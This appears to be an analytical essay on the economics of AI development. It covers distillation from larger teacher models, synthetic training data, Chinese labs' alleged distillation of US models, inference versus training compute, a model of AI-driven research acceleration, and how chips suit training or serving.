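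When the right method for a task is known, a small model's teacher doesn't have to be a language model. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a task whose answers can be checked exactly, using examples from either a simple algorithm or Anthropic's models. With 148 examples from each, the algorithm's examples worked better.

### The Phi models and rewritten text

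Microsoft's Phi models were early evidence that training on text from other models could make a small model capable. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) describes how Phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, learned from about 7 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks. In 2023 it solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, matching models ten times its size. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, got about 40% of its training text from other models and beat GPT-4o on GPQA and a set of mathematics problems.

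Writing textbooks from scratch proved hard to scale because somebody has to list everything the model should know, and the model doesn't learn what the list leaves out. Later Phi versions went back to mixing in web text. Tramel, who works on synthetic data at Nvidia, thinks the web already contains the knowledge but mostly presents it badly, so it is better to have a model reword existing pages.

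Rewriting training text doesn't take a large model. Tramel cites a comparison in which an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb, a collection of rewritten web text, matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text. Training on BeyondWeb took 1.25 × 10²¹ FLOP, including the rewriting, compared with 8.64 × 10²¹ for ordinary training. The model that did the rewriting had 3 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter rewriter produced no better text. The total leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter, but a 3-billion-parameter model takes little compute to train and can rewrite text for any number of other models.

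So this part of Karpathy's argument depends on a model that can paraphrase, and that model can be smaller than the one it helps. Writing correct solutions to hard problems is more demanding, so a strong teacher model is much more useful for that task.

### Getting better without a stronger model

Models can also learn from their own output. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had models write solutions to programming problems, then trained each model on its own solutions without checking whether they worked. Six models from three families improved substantially on LiveCodeBench. The unchecked solutions may have helped because the researchers cut off the less likely tokens when sampling, so the training text was probably a cleaner version of what each model would have written anyway.

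Training a model on its own output doesn't always work. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a model improved by training on its own code only when a strict test decided which programs to keep. A looser filter did no better than the control. Tidying up a model's existing habits can only improve it so far, whereas a strict test adds information the model didn't have. Developers can also now get more out of a single pass or fail grade. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes a concurrent method in which a model revises its own attempts, which turns one grade for the whole answer into a signal for every token.

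The strongest evidence that a model can improve without learning from a better one comes from reinforcement learning with automatic grading. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, starting from a model that had learned only to predict text, and its score on the AIME math exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero was very large, though, so the result shows only that the leading model doesn't need a teacher.

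Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that smaller developers don't need a larger model first. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, says a larger "teacher" model's answers are mainly a cheap way to get reinforcement learning started. Without them, a developer could have its own model attempt each problem many times, train it on the correct solutions, and repeat. This works but uses more compute. The developer could also pay human experts to write solutions. Beren says that American developers already do this through data companies, and that Chinese developers distill because models are much cheaper and easier to work with than people.

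Microsoft trained MAI Thinking 1 without distilling from other companies' models, and it scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). Bouchard, in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, notes that Microsoft still used self-distillation and synthetic environments during reinforcement learning. Beren doubts that anyone can still remove all AI-written reasoning from web text. MAI Thinking 1 uses 35 billion parameters per token but has about a trillion in total, so it is small only by the first measure.

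Better chips and serving software can also make answers cheaper without a new model. Tramel estimates that generating a billion tokens with the same 3-billion-parameter model costs $14 to $35 on an Nvidia H100 and $0.75 to $3.70 on the newer B200 with lower-precision arithmetic, roughly a tenfold saving. These improvements make existing abilities cheaper to use but can't give a small model new ones.

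### What small models still lack

Small models are most clearly limited in how many facts they can recall. In results DeepSeek collected, OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of its first reasoning model, scored 63.6% on the AIME math competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, o1-mini scored 7.0% and GPT-4o scored 38.2%. OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, but the scores are consistent with reasoning compressing well into a smaller model and facts compressing poorly.

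Training can raise this limit somewhat. Tramel cites an 8-billion-parameter model that learned its facts through varied exercises, such as timelines, concept maps and mnemonics, and matched the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at recalling rare facts. The small model can presumably still store fewer facts overall, so a developer has to choose which ones to teach it.

Distilled skills can also be narrow. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. But it scored about half as high as GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, and on GPQA Diamond it scored 33.8% against GPT-4o's 49.9%. Guessing among GPQA's four choices would score 25%.

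Some student models stop working properly when trained by an unsuitable teacher. Liu and colleagues used one outside teacher, the strongest model in their experiment, for four subjects at once. The student's scores fell to zero on most of them. It also repeated itself without stopping and wrote Chinese characters in reply to English prompts.

Models below a certain size may not be able to learn to reason by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and showed no meaningful improvement on AIME. The team saw large gains only after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

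But in another experiment DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone on a 7-billion-parameter model that specialized in mathematics, and it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024. The ordinary instruction-following version of that model scored 7.9%. So the minimum size depends on what the model learned beforehand. A teacher lowers it further, since DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%. (It may have started from a better base model, so the teacher can't take all the credit.)

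Small models trained on synthetic text still need real text. Tramel cites a study of more than 1,000 models by Kang and colleagues, which found that purely synthetic text did no better than ordinary web text. Models learned five to ten times faster from a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text. Textbook-style text was harmful in large proportions, but rewritten web pages were not.

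### Catching up with the leaders

Some people see the progress of open-weight models as proof that cheap models depend on expensive ones. They argue that because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, those developers must be copying American models. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026 on Epoch's capabilities index, as *The Epoch Brief* reported in June. The average gap of 8 points is similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

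There is good evidence that some small capable models do need a larger model first. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and says MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

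In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of making distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The advisory says distillation saves these companies time and money. It also says DeepSeek used American models to train V3 and R1. If so, R1-Zero is a weaker example of learning without a teacher, because it started from V3's base model.

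Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. The technique is standard, and both Anthropic and the US agencies call it generally legitimate. They object to the fake accounts and to companies breaking terms of service that forbid using the models' answers to build competitors. DeepSeek's published account of R1-Zero is the most substantial technical response to the charge that Chinese developers depend on US models.

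In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimates how much the copied material could have helped. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he puts the total for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens of worked answers. Lambert thinks the Moonshot and MiniMax total is enough to noticeably improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. He also thinks Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look a little closer to the leaders than they are.

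Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says distillation is most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics problems where American models are far ahead. Even then, the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert says open projects have struggled to replace their older teachers with the newest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better.

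The four-month lag doesn't show how much the Chinese developers depend on American models, because a developer that copied nothing could also be four months behind. If the leaders' effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows 14-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed for a leading developer, it grows about 2.4-fold in four months. An independent developer with about 40% of the leaders' effective compute and the same growth rate would therefore always be four months behind.

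Chinese developers probably have much less than 40%. MiniMax spent about 2% as much on research compute in 2025 as OpenAI, and by the same arithmetic it should have been nearly a year and a half behind. The calculation is crude, and MiniMax may not have been the best open-weight developer, but the result suggests that open-weight developers get something from the leaders.

Developers can also learn from each other without using Claude's answers. They read each other's papers and know from a rival's product that an idea works, which saves them from paying for failed experiments. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that companies with little compute will discover new methods faster than companies with a lot of it, and treats replicating the leaders' innovations as a separate way to keep up. If followers catch up mostly by replicating those innovations, they depend much more on the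 leaders' research than on the leaders' large models.

Better evidence would come from completely cutting off Chinese labs' access to the models they distill, which nobody has managed so far. Beren expects that this would hardly slow Chinese progress. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, losing access would be a temporary setback that hurt independent developers more than the big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. If Anthropic and the US agencies are right, Chinese labs' lag should grow substantially.

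### Who pays for the teacher

Even if a larger teacher model is helpful rather than necessary, someone has to pay to develop it, and copying makes that investment less attractive. At $10 per million tokens, Lambert's upper estimate of 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, while the teacher's developer might have spent $1 billion. The copier still has to train its own model and run its own reinforcement learning, but it avoids the largest expense, which is developing the teacher.

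Suppose rivals can match a new model four months after it comes out and sell their version at close to cost. To earn back the $1 billion it spent on training in that time, the developer needs to make $250 million a month more than it spends on running the model. With a lead of a year, it would need only $83 million a month. Anthropic earned about $2 billion a month more than it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so a billion-dollar teacher model looks affordable for now. But if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and chips get 1.5 times cheaper a year, the same kind of teacher will cost about $11 billion in two years. With a four-month lead, the developer would then need almost $2.8 billion a month.

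AI companies can make copying harder. Several already hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says it is building ways to detect suspicious traffic. A company could also keep its best model inside its own products, or use it only to teach the smaller models it sells. Rivals could still copy the smaller models, but would learn less from them. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling developers access to its models, because too much of its business depends on those sales. If Anthropic withheld its best model, it would lose revenue that pays for the next one.

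American companies also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines trained the base version of its Inkling model itself, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. This was lawful because Kimi is an open-weight model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the same use of GPT and Claude. If Moonshot did learn from Claude, some of the capability Anthropic paid to develop may have reached Inkling through Kimi. American companies could address this by selling the right to distill their models, as Google already does in a limited way with Gemini.

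### A long halt as a test

The clearest test of how much small models depend on larger teachers would be for every leading developer to stop training larger models for a long time but keep working on small ones. If the cost of existing abilities kept falling by something like 13-fold a year, developers would clearly not need ever larger models to make cheap ones. If the fall slowed to the rate at which chips improve, Karpathy would look right.

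In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay is too short to show much. At Roodman's average rate, the cost of a given score falls by about a quarter in six weeks, and actual costs vary by far more than that whenever a new model appears. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research, and its competitors did not have to stop.

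A longer halt by one company would have the same problem, because other companies could supply new teacher models. Developers could also keep distilling existing large models for some time, since they haven't yet distilled everything they can from them. Even if small models do depend on large ones, prices might keep falling for a year before the halt had a noticeable effect.

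## Whether cheaper inference leaves more or less compute for training

AI developers use their own models to help build new ones. The models generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning and some of the training text, and AI agents help with experiments, so cheaper inference makes the next model cheaper to build. But customers use more AI when it gets cheaper, and the extra use can take more chips than the savings freed.

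### Inference inside reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer is training a model with 100 billion active parameters to solve mathematics problems. In one round, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, or 160 million tokens in all. A program checks the answers using almost no compute.

By the earlier count of 10 FLOP per parameter for each token (2 to write it, 2 to reread it and 6 to adjust the parameters), the whole round takes 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and writing accounts for a fifth of that. But writing can still take up most of the chip time, because a chip that writes one token at a time often sits idle while data arrives from memory. The other two steps process whole attempts at once, which keeps the chip busy.

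The table shows the chip time for this round on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, assuming they reach 30% of that speed when rereading and adjusting.

| Speed when writing, as a share of peak | Chip-hours for writing | Chip-hours for everything else | Writing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 296 | 119 | 71% |
| 10% | 89 | 119 | 43% |
| 30% | 30 | 119 | 20% |

No leading developer has published how its own training divides between writing attempts and everything else, so choosing the right row is guesswork. Writing's share also rises when the developer discards attempts. If it trains on only four of the 16, everything else takes about 30 chip-hours, and writing takes 75% of the time even at a tenth of peak speed.

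Anything that reduces the chip time needed to write text for customers also reduces it in this round. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the best versions of speculative decoding triple writing speed when memory is the limit. For a developer writing at 3% of peak speed, that would cut the round from 415 chip-hours to 217. Speculative decoding would do little for a developer who already writes at 30% of peak speed and has no spare arithmetic capacity.

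Developers can also generate practice attempts more cheaply than answers for customers, because nobody is waiting for the attempts and the chips can work on many at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a published test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. With five requests at once, the system generated 161 tokens a second for each, or about 800 in total. With 1,536 requests, it generated only 32 tokens a second for each but about 48,900 in total, 61 times as many. At that slower speed, an attempt of 100,000 tokens would take 52 minutes, and if the training round can't end until the longest attempt does, some chips will sit idle.

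If writing took one-thirteenth as many chip-hours and the other steps stayed the same, the whole round would fall from 415 chip-hours to about 141, a reduction of less than threefold. A model with fewer active parameters saves more because it reduces the compute needed for all three steps.

The gain in ability is even smaller. A developer who gets nearly twice as many training rounds from the same chips could expect to score four or five points higher on the AIME mathematics contest, if scores rise at the rate shown in OpenAI's o1 chart.

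### Writing training text and running experiments

Inference can take an even larger share of the compute when a model writes training text that is hard to get right. If the model writing the text is the same size as the student, and one solution in ten passes a test, each token that the student trains on takes 20 FLOP per parameter to write and 6 to learn from. Inference is then 77% of the total, and halving the compute used for it would cut the total by 38%. Rewriting web pages takes a much smaller share, about 12% of the compute in the BeyondWeb comparison.

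Toby Ord, the philosopher who estimated the returns to reinforcement learning, has also studied inference during training. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report for the research institute GovAI, Ord (2025) argues that developers are short of good text more than of text in general. The internet holds about 30 times as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Yet court documents show that Meta trained on a Russian repository of copyrighted books, without permission, because it couldn't reach GPT-4's level otherwise.

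Ord suggests pre-training the next model partly on a reasoning model's best tested proofs and programs. A model could also write many essays, edit them heavily and keep those it judged best, or filter poor material out of human writing. If this works, extra inference would increase the value of training compute by giving developers enough good text to make larger pre-training runs worthwhile again.

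AI companies also use inference to run agents that do research. Elliot Stewart of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was soaring. The savings from cheaper tokens depend on how much chip time an experiment needs. If an agent uses $50 of tokens to set up a test that takes $500 of chip time, making tokens 13 times cheaper reduces the total cost by only 8%. If the test takes $5 of chip time, the same change reduces the total by 84%. Cheap agents are therefore most useful for writing code, reading results and running small trials, while large trial runs would cost nearly as much as before.

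### Amplifying a model and distilling the result

A developer can repeat a cycle many times in which it gives a model extra inference to improve its performance, then trains the model to perform that well without the extra inference. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification. The best example is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned the board game Go.

AlphaGo Zero started as a network with random weights that took a board position, suggested moves and estimated who would win. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search program called the network thousands of times to explore what might follow, which produced much better moves than the network's initial suggestions. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games. The improved network guided the next round of searches, and the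 cycle repeated.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to zero. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, about 1,160 rounds by Ord's calculation.

Nearly all the compute probably went into inference. By the two rules of thumb, training on a position takes as much arithmetic as three calls to the network, but the search made thousands of calls to produce that position. If each call had taken half as much arithmetic, DeepMind could have run almost twice as many games on the same chips.

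Training didn't remove the need for inference afterwards either. Without search, the final system played at a professional level on its first guess alone, with an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055. With search, which took thousands of calls a move, it was rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players.

With a language model, the developer would have the model reason at length, train it to give equally good answers with little reasoning, and repeat the process with the improved model. Ord thinks this could speed up AI progress a lot, but isn't sure that it will work. The gains might run out after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model. Much of what people ask of language models also lacks an exact score like the one in Go. When Ord wrote in October 2025, no company had publicly shown the method working for language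 models over many rounds. Cursor's use of hints to improve Composer resembles a single round.

### Tadepalli's model of AI research

If AI systems do part of the research that improves AI, cheaper inference lets the same chips do more research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI asks whether this could make progress accelerate without more chips or staff, a scenario economists call a software-driven intelligence explosion.

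The model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of compute. The tasks depend on each other, so a large amount of one can't fully make up for a lack of another. This leads to two limits on total research, measured in the work of human researchers:

- research ≤ L + X
- research ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

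L is the number of human researchers, X is the number of human researchers the AI systems are equivalent to, and α is the share of tasks AI can do. The parameter σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli's main estimate of it is 0.61.

Efficiency and capability can't replace each other. If AI can do half of the tasks at a company with 1,000 researchers, the second limit is about 5,900 researchers' worth of work, however cheap inference becomes, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 99% of the tasks but the company's chips can only run the equivalent of 500 researchers, the first limit is 1,500 researchers' worth of work.

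New ideas also get harder to find, so efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough to make up for it. Tadepalli measures this with a "return" for each. A return of 1 means that doubling all the research done so far doubles AI's efficiency or, for capability, doubles the second limit. If both returns are above 1, each round of progress more than makes up for the added difficulty of the next.

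For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a given task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two rates is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can do has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. The spread of task lengths in METR's tests implies that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting return for capability is 3.45.

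| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. On these numbers, the cost of running AI is more likely to hold back this kind of progress than a lack of new abilities. Tadepalli says the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it is only a share of draws from ranges of published estimates.

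The efficiency estimate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Tadepalli combined four estimates that range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest gives a return of about 0.1 and the highest gives 1.36. Roodman's figure of a 13-fold fall in the cost of reaching a given score would give a return of about 3, but much of that fall may come from better chips and lower profit margins, which a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't rely on.

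The lowest estimate comes from retraining old model designs with and without individual improvements. Training efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that don't depend on scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. If inference follows the same pattern, AI would get cheaper to run much more slowly once training runs stopped growing.

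In Tadepalli's model, "compute" covers only the inference that runs AI researchers. The model leaves out the compute for training runs and experiments, and how a company divides its chips among all three uses. An AI researcher that designs a thousand experiments still has to wait for chips to run them. Tadepalli also attributes more than half of the growth in METR's task lengths to growing compute.

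Counting experiments as research input could change the result. If they made up half of that input and the compute for them had grown threefold a year, research input would have grown faster than staff numbers, and the efficiency return would drop from 1.07 to about 0.94, just below the threshold. The model also leaves out AI that does all of the research, or that chooses research directions better than any person.

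Tadepalli concludes that governments that want to slow AI could do more by slowing efficiency gains than by slowing capability gains. At the main estimate, lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. Most existing rules are based on the size of training runs. But a rule that slowed efficiency gains would also make AI more expensive for ordinary users, and the comparison between the two kinds of rule is incomplete because the model leaves out training compute.

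### When cheaper tokens take more chips

The compute needed to serve users is the number of tasks multiplied by the compute per task. Suppose the compute per task falls 13-fold. If people then run five times as many tasks, total inference compute falls to about 38% of its earlier level. If they run 20 times as many, it rises to about 154%. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this kind of rise in 1865, using the example of coal. Better steam engines needed less coal for each job, but Britain burned more coal in total.

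The 13-fold fall is in price, and the compute needed for a task has probably fallen more slowly. On GPQA Diamond, the MIT study attributed only a 3.2-fold yearly gain to better algorithms. Better chips add to this gain, but a developer has to buy them first. On its existing chips, a fivefold rise in use with 3.2 times less compute per task would raise inference compute by 56%. So fivefold growth in use can free chips or require more of them, depending on how much of the price fall comes from using less compute per task.

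It is easier to see how fast AI use is growing than why. In a May 2026 article for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla compared demand for tokens with what the world's chips could supply. They imagined all 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025, about 40% of all AI compute, running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

| Tokens the model reads in each request | Tokens the chips could write per second |
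|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Each request in the table asks for 1,000 tokens of output. Demand is estimated at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, based partly on a scenario in which every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. The chips could easily meet that demand if requests had short inputs, but not if they had the longest inputs in the table, which resemble those of an agent working through a large codebase.

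Epoch AI estimates that this supply of compute grows about 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, has been growing about tenfold a year. These measures of demand are rough, since they mix small models with large ones and input with output. If they are about right, the compute used for an average token would have to fall about threefold a year for supply to keep up. That is close to the 3.2-fold yearly gain from algorithms, so supply and demand could roughly balance. But part of that gain comes from models writing shorter answers, which doesn't reduce the compute per token, and longer requests increase it.

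Newer figures for supply are higher. The 4.6-fold yearly growth in the world's capacity to run agents, mentioned earlier, is an estimate by Jason Li of Epoch AI, based on an index he explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). Even at that rate, tenfold yearly growth in demand would roughly double the ratio of demand to supply each year.

Emberson and Sevilla expect that a shortage would raise the price of the largest models, while everyday users would move to smaller ones that would soon match today's best. Anthropic has already reduced customers' quotas at busy times. Moving simple questions to a small model is one way to leave more chips for training, because the small model needs fewer chips to answer them. But the company may instead use the freed chips to serve customers who want the large model.

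Demand is rising because models have improved, as well as because tokens are cheaper. People now use agents for long programming jobs that earlier models couldn't do. Part of the growth in inference is therefore a result of earlier training, and would have happened even if prices had stayed the same.

### Sales that pay for training

When use grows faster than cost falls, a company needs more chips to serve its customers, but it also has more revenue to buy them. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, half for inference and half for training. It charges customers twice what their inference costs, so its sales pay for all 100 units. The cost of a task then falls 13-fold, and the company cuts its prices by the same factor unless the table shows otherwise.

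| What happens | Compute for inference | Left for training if the company can't get more chips | Training compute that sales can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Use grows 5-fold | 19 | 81 | 19 |
| Use grows 13-fold | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Use grows 20-fold | 77 | 23 | 77 |
| Use grows 5-fold, prices fall only 5-fold | 19 | 81 | 81 |

If the number of chips is fixed, training gains compute when demand grows slowly and loses it when demand grows quickly. If money is the limit, the reverse is true. A 20-fold rise in use displaces training from the existing chips, but brings in enough money for the company to buy more chips and train more than before. A fivefold rise leaves plenty of chips free, but brings in too little revenue for the company to keep paying for them.

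A company benefits most when its prices fall more slowly than its costs, because it then keeps part of the saving as well as the chips that inference no longer needs. Competition usually ends this advantage within months, and sooner when rivals can distill the company's models, so making inference cheaper is most valuable to a developer that does it first.

Recent growth looks more like the 20-fold case with new chips available. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell during 2025, but the company's total compute quadrupled. If the research share fell from two-thirds in 2024 to half in 2025, research still got three times as much compute as in 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

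Much of the money for OpenAI's compute comes from investors rather than customers. Strong sales help the company raise this money, but investors could stop providing it even while demand keeps rising. The company would then have to pay for chips out of sales alone, and its training budget would be what the last column of the table shows.

Ord points out that smaller companies can compete more easily when a model needs a lot of inference per answer, because each customer is then expensive to serve. Cheaper inference restores the advantage of spreading training costs over many customers.

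### Chips that suit one use better than the other

Training and serving a model place different demands on a chip, a difference left out of the discussion so far. Arithmetic speed usually limits how fast a chip can train a model or read a request, while memory speed often limits how fast it can write a response.

Emberson and Sevilla work this through for a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs about 0.87 milliseconds to read it once. Writing a 1,000-token response therefore takes at least 0.87 seconds, whether the rack has one user or hundreds. By their formula, adding users makes each token cheaper until the rack has about 870 at once, when arithmetic becomes the limit. Real systems are slower. To match 111 test runs, they had to assume that chips reach 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of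 their stated memory speed. Some of the loss in memory speed comes from chips waiting for each other.

Agents make memory matter more because they carry long histories from step to step. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, notes that long conversations strain a chip's fast memory, so providers move saved results to slower storage and back. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius in which eight chips with shared storage for these results generated 3.7 times as many tokens an hour as the same chips without it. Without the storage, 60% of the text the system read was text it had already processed. WEKA and Nebius both sell products of this kind, so the gain may be at the high end.

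Li's index therefore gives a very different ranking from arithmetic speed alone. According to Nexithon Technologies, Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 can do about 25 times as much agent work as the older H100, although it is only 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. Much of the difference comes from links between chips. A GB300 in a group of 72 does about 1.9 times as much agent work as a chip of the same generation in a group of eight. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that in Nvidia's own test, each GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 for each H200, which has more memory than the H100.

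These ratios affect which chips a developer should move. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 GB300s, and that training speed is proportional to arithmetic speed. The table shows capacity in thousands of H100 equivalents.

| Who does what | Training capacity | Agent capacity |
|---|---|---|
| H100s train, GB300s serve agents | 100 | 2,500 |
| GB300s train, H100s serve agents | 250 | 100 |

Swapping the chips gives the developer 2.5 times as much training but cuts its agent work by 96%. If the H100s are training and the developer moves a tenth of them to serving customers, its agent capacity rises by only 0.4%, while training slows by 10%. Keeping older chips on training therefore takes very little capacity from customers who run agents.

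The example exaggerates the difference, because large training runs also need fast memory and links between chips, and H100s do better on short chats with small models. Ord notes that training also benefits from having its chips in one data center, while inference can run in many places. A developer that rents scattered chips can use them to serve customers or generate training text, but may not be able to combine them for a pre-training run.

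Developers may find it harder to keep training and inference on separate chips as training changes. Pre-training runs fairly well on older chips, but reinforcement learning and AI research agents generate a lot of text, so they need the same new chips that customers' agents need. A developer can split the work by having GB300s generate the attempts while H100s process them and update the model's parameters, if it can send the results back and forth quickly enough.

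Chips for training and inference may also become more different. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that agents differ widely in how much arithmetic they need for each unit of memory, and predicts more specialized chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX for inference. Specialized chips would make inference cheaper, but a developer couldn't easily move them to training if demand for inference fell. They could still generate text needed for training, for example by producing practice attempts for the next model while customers are asleep.
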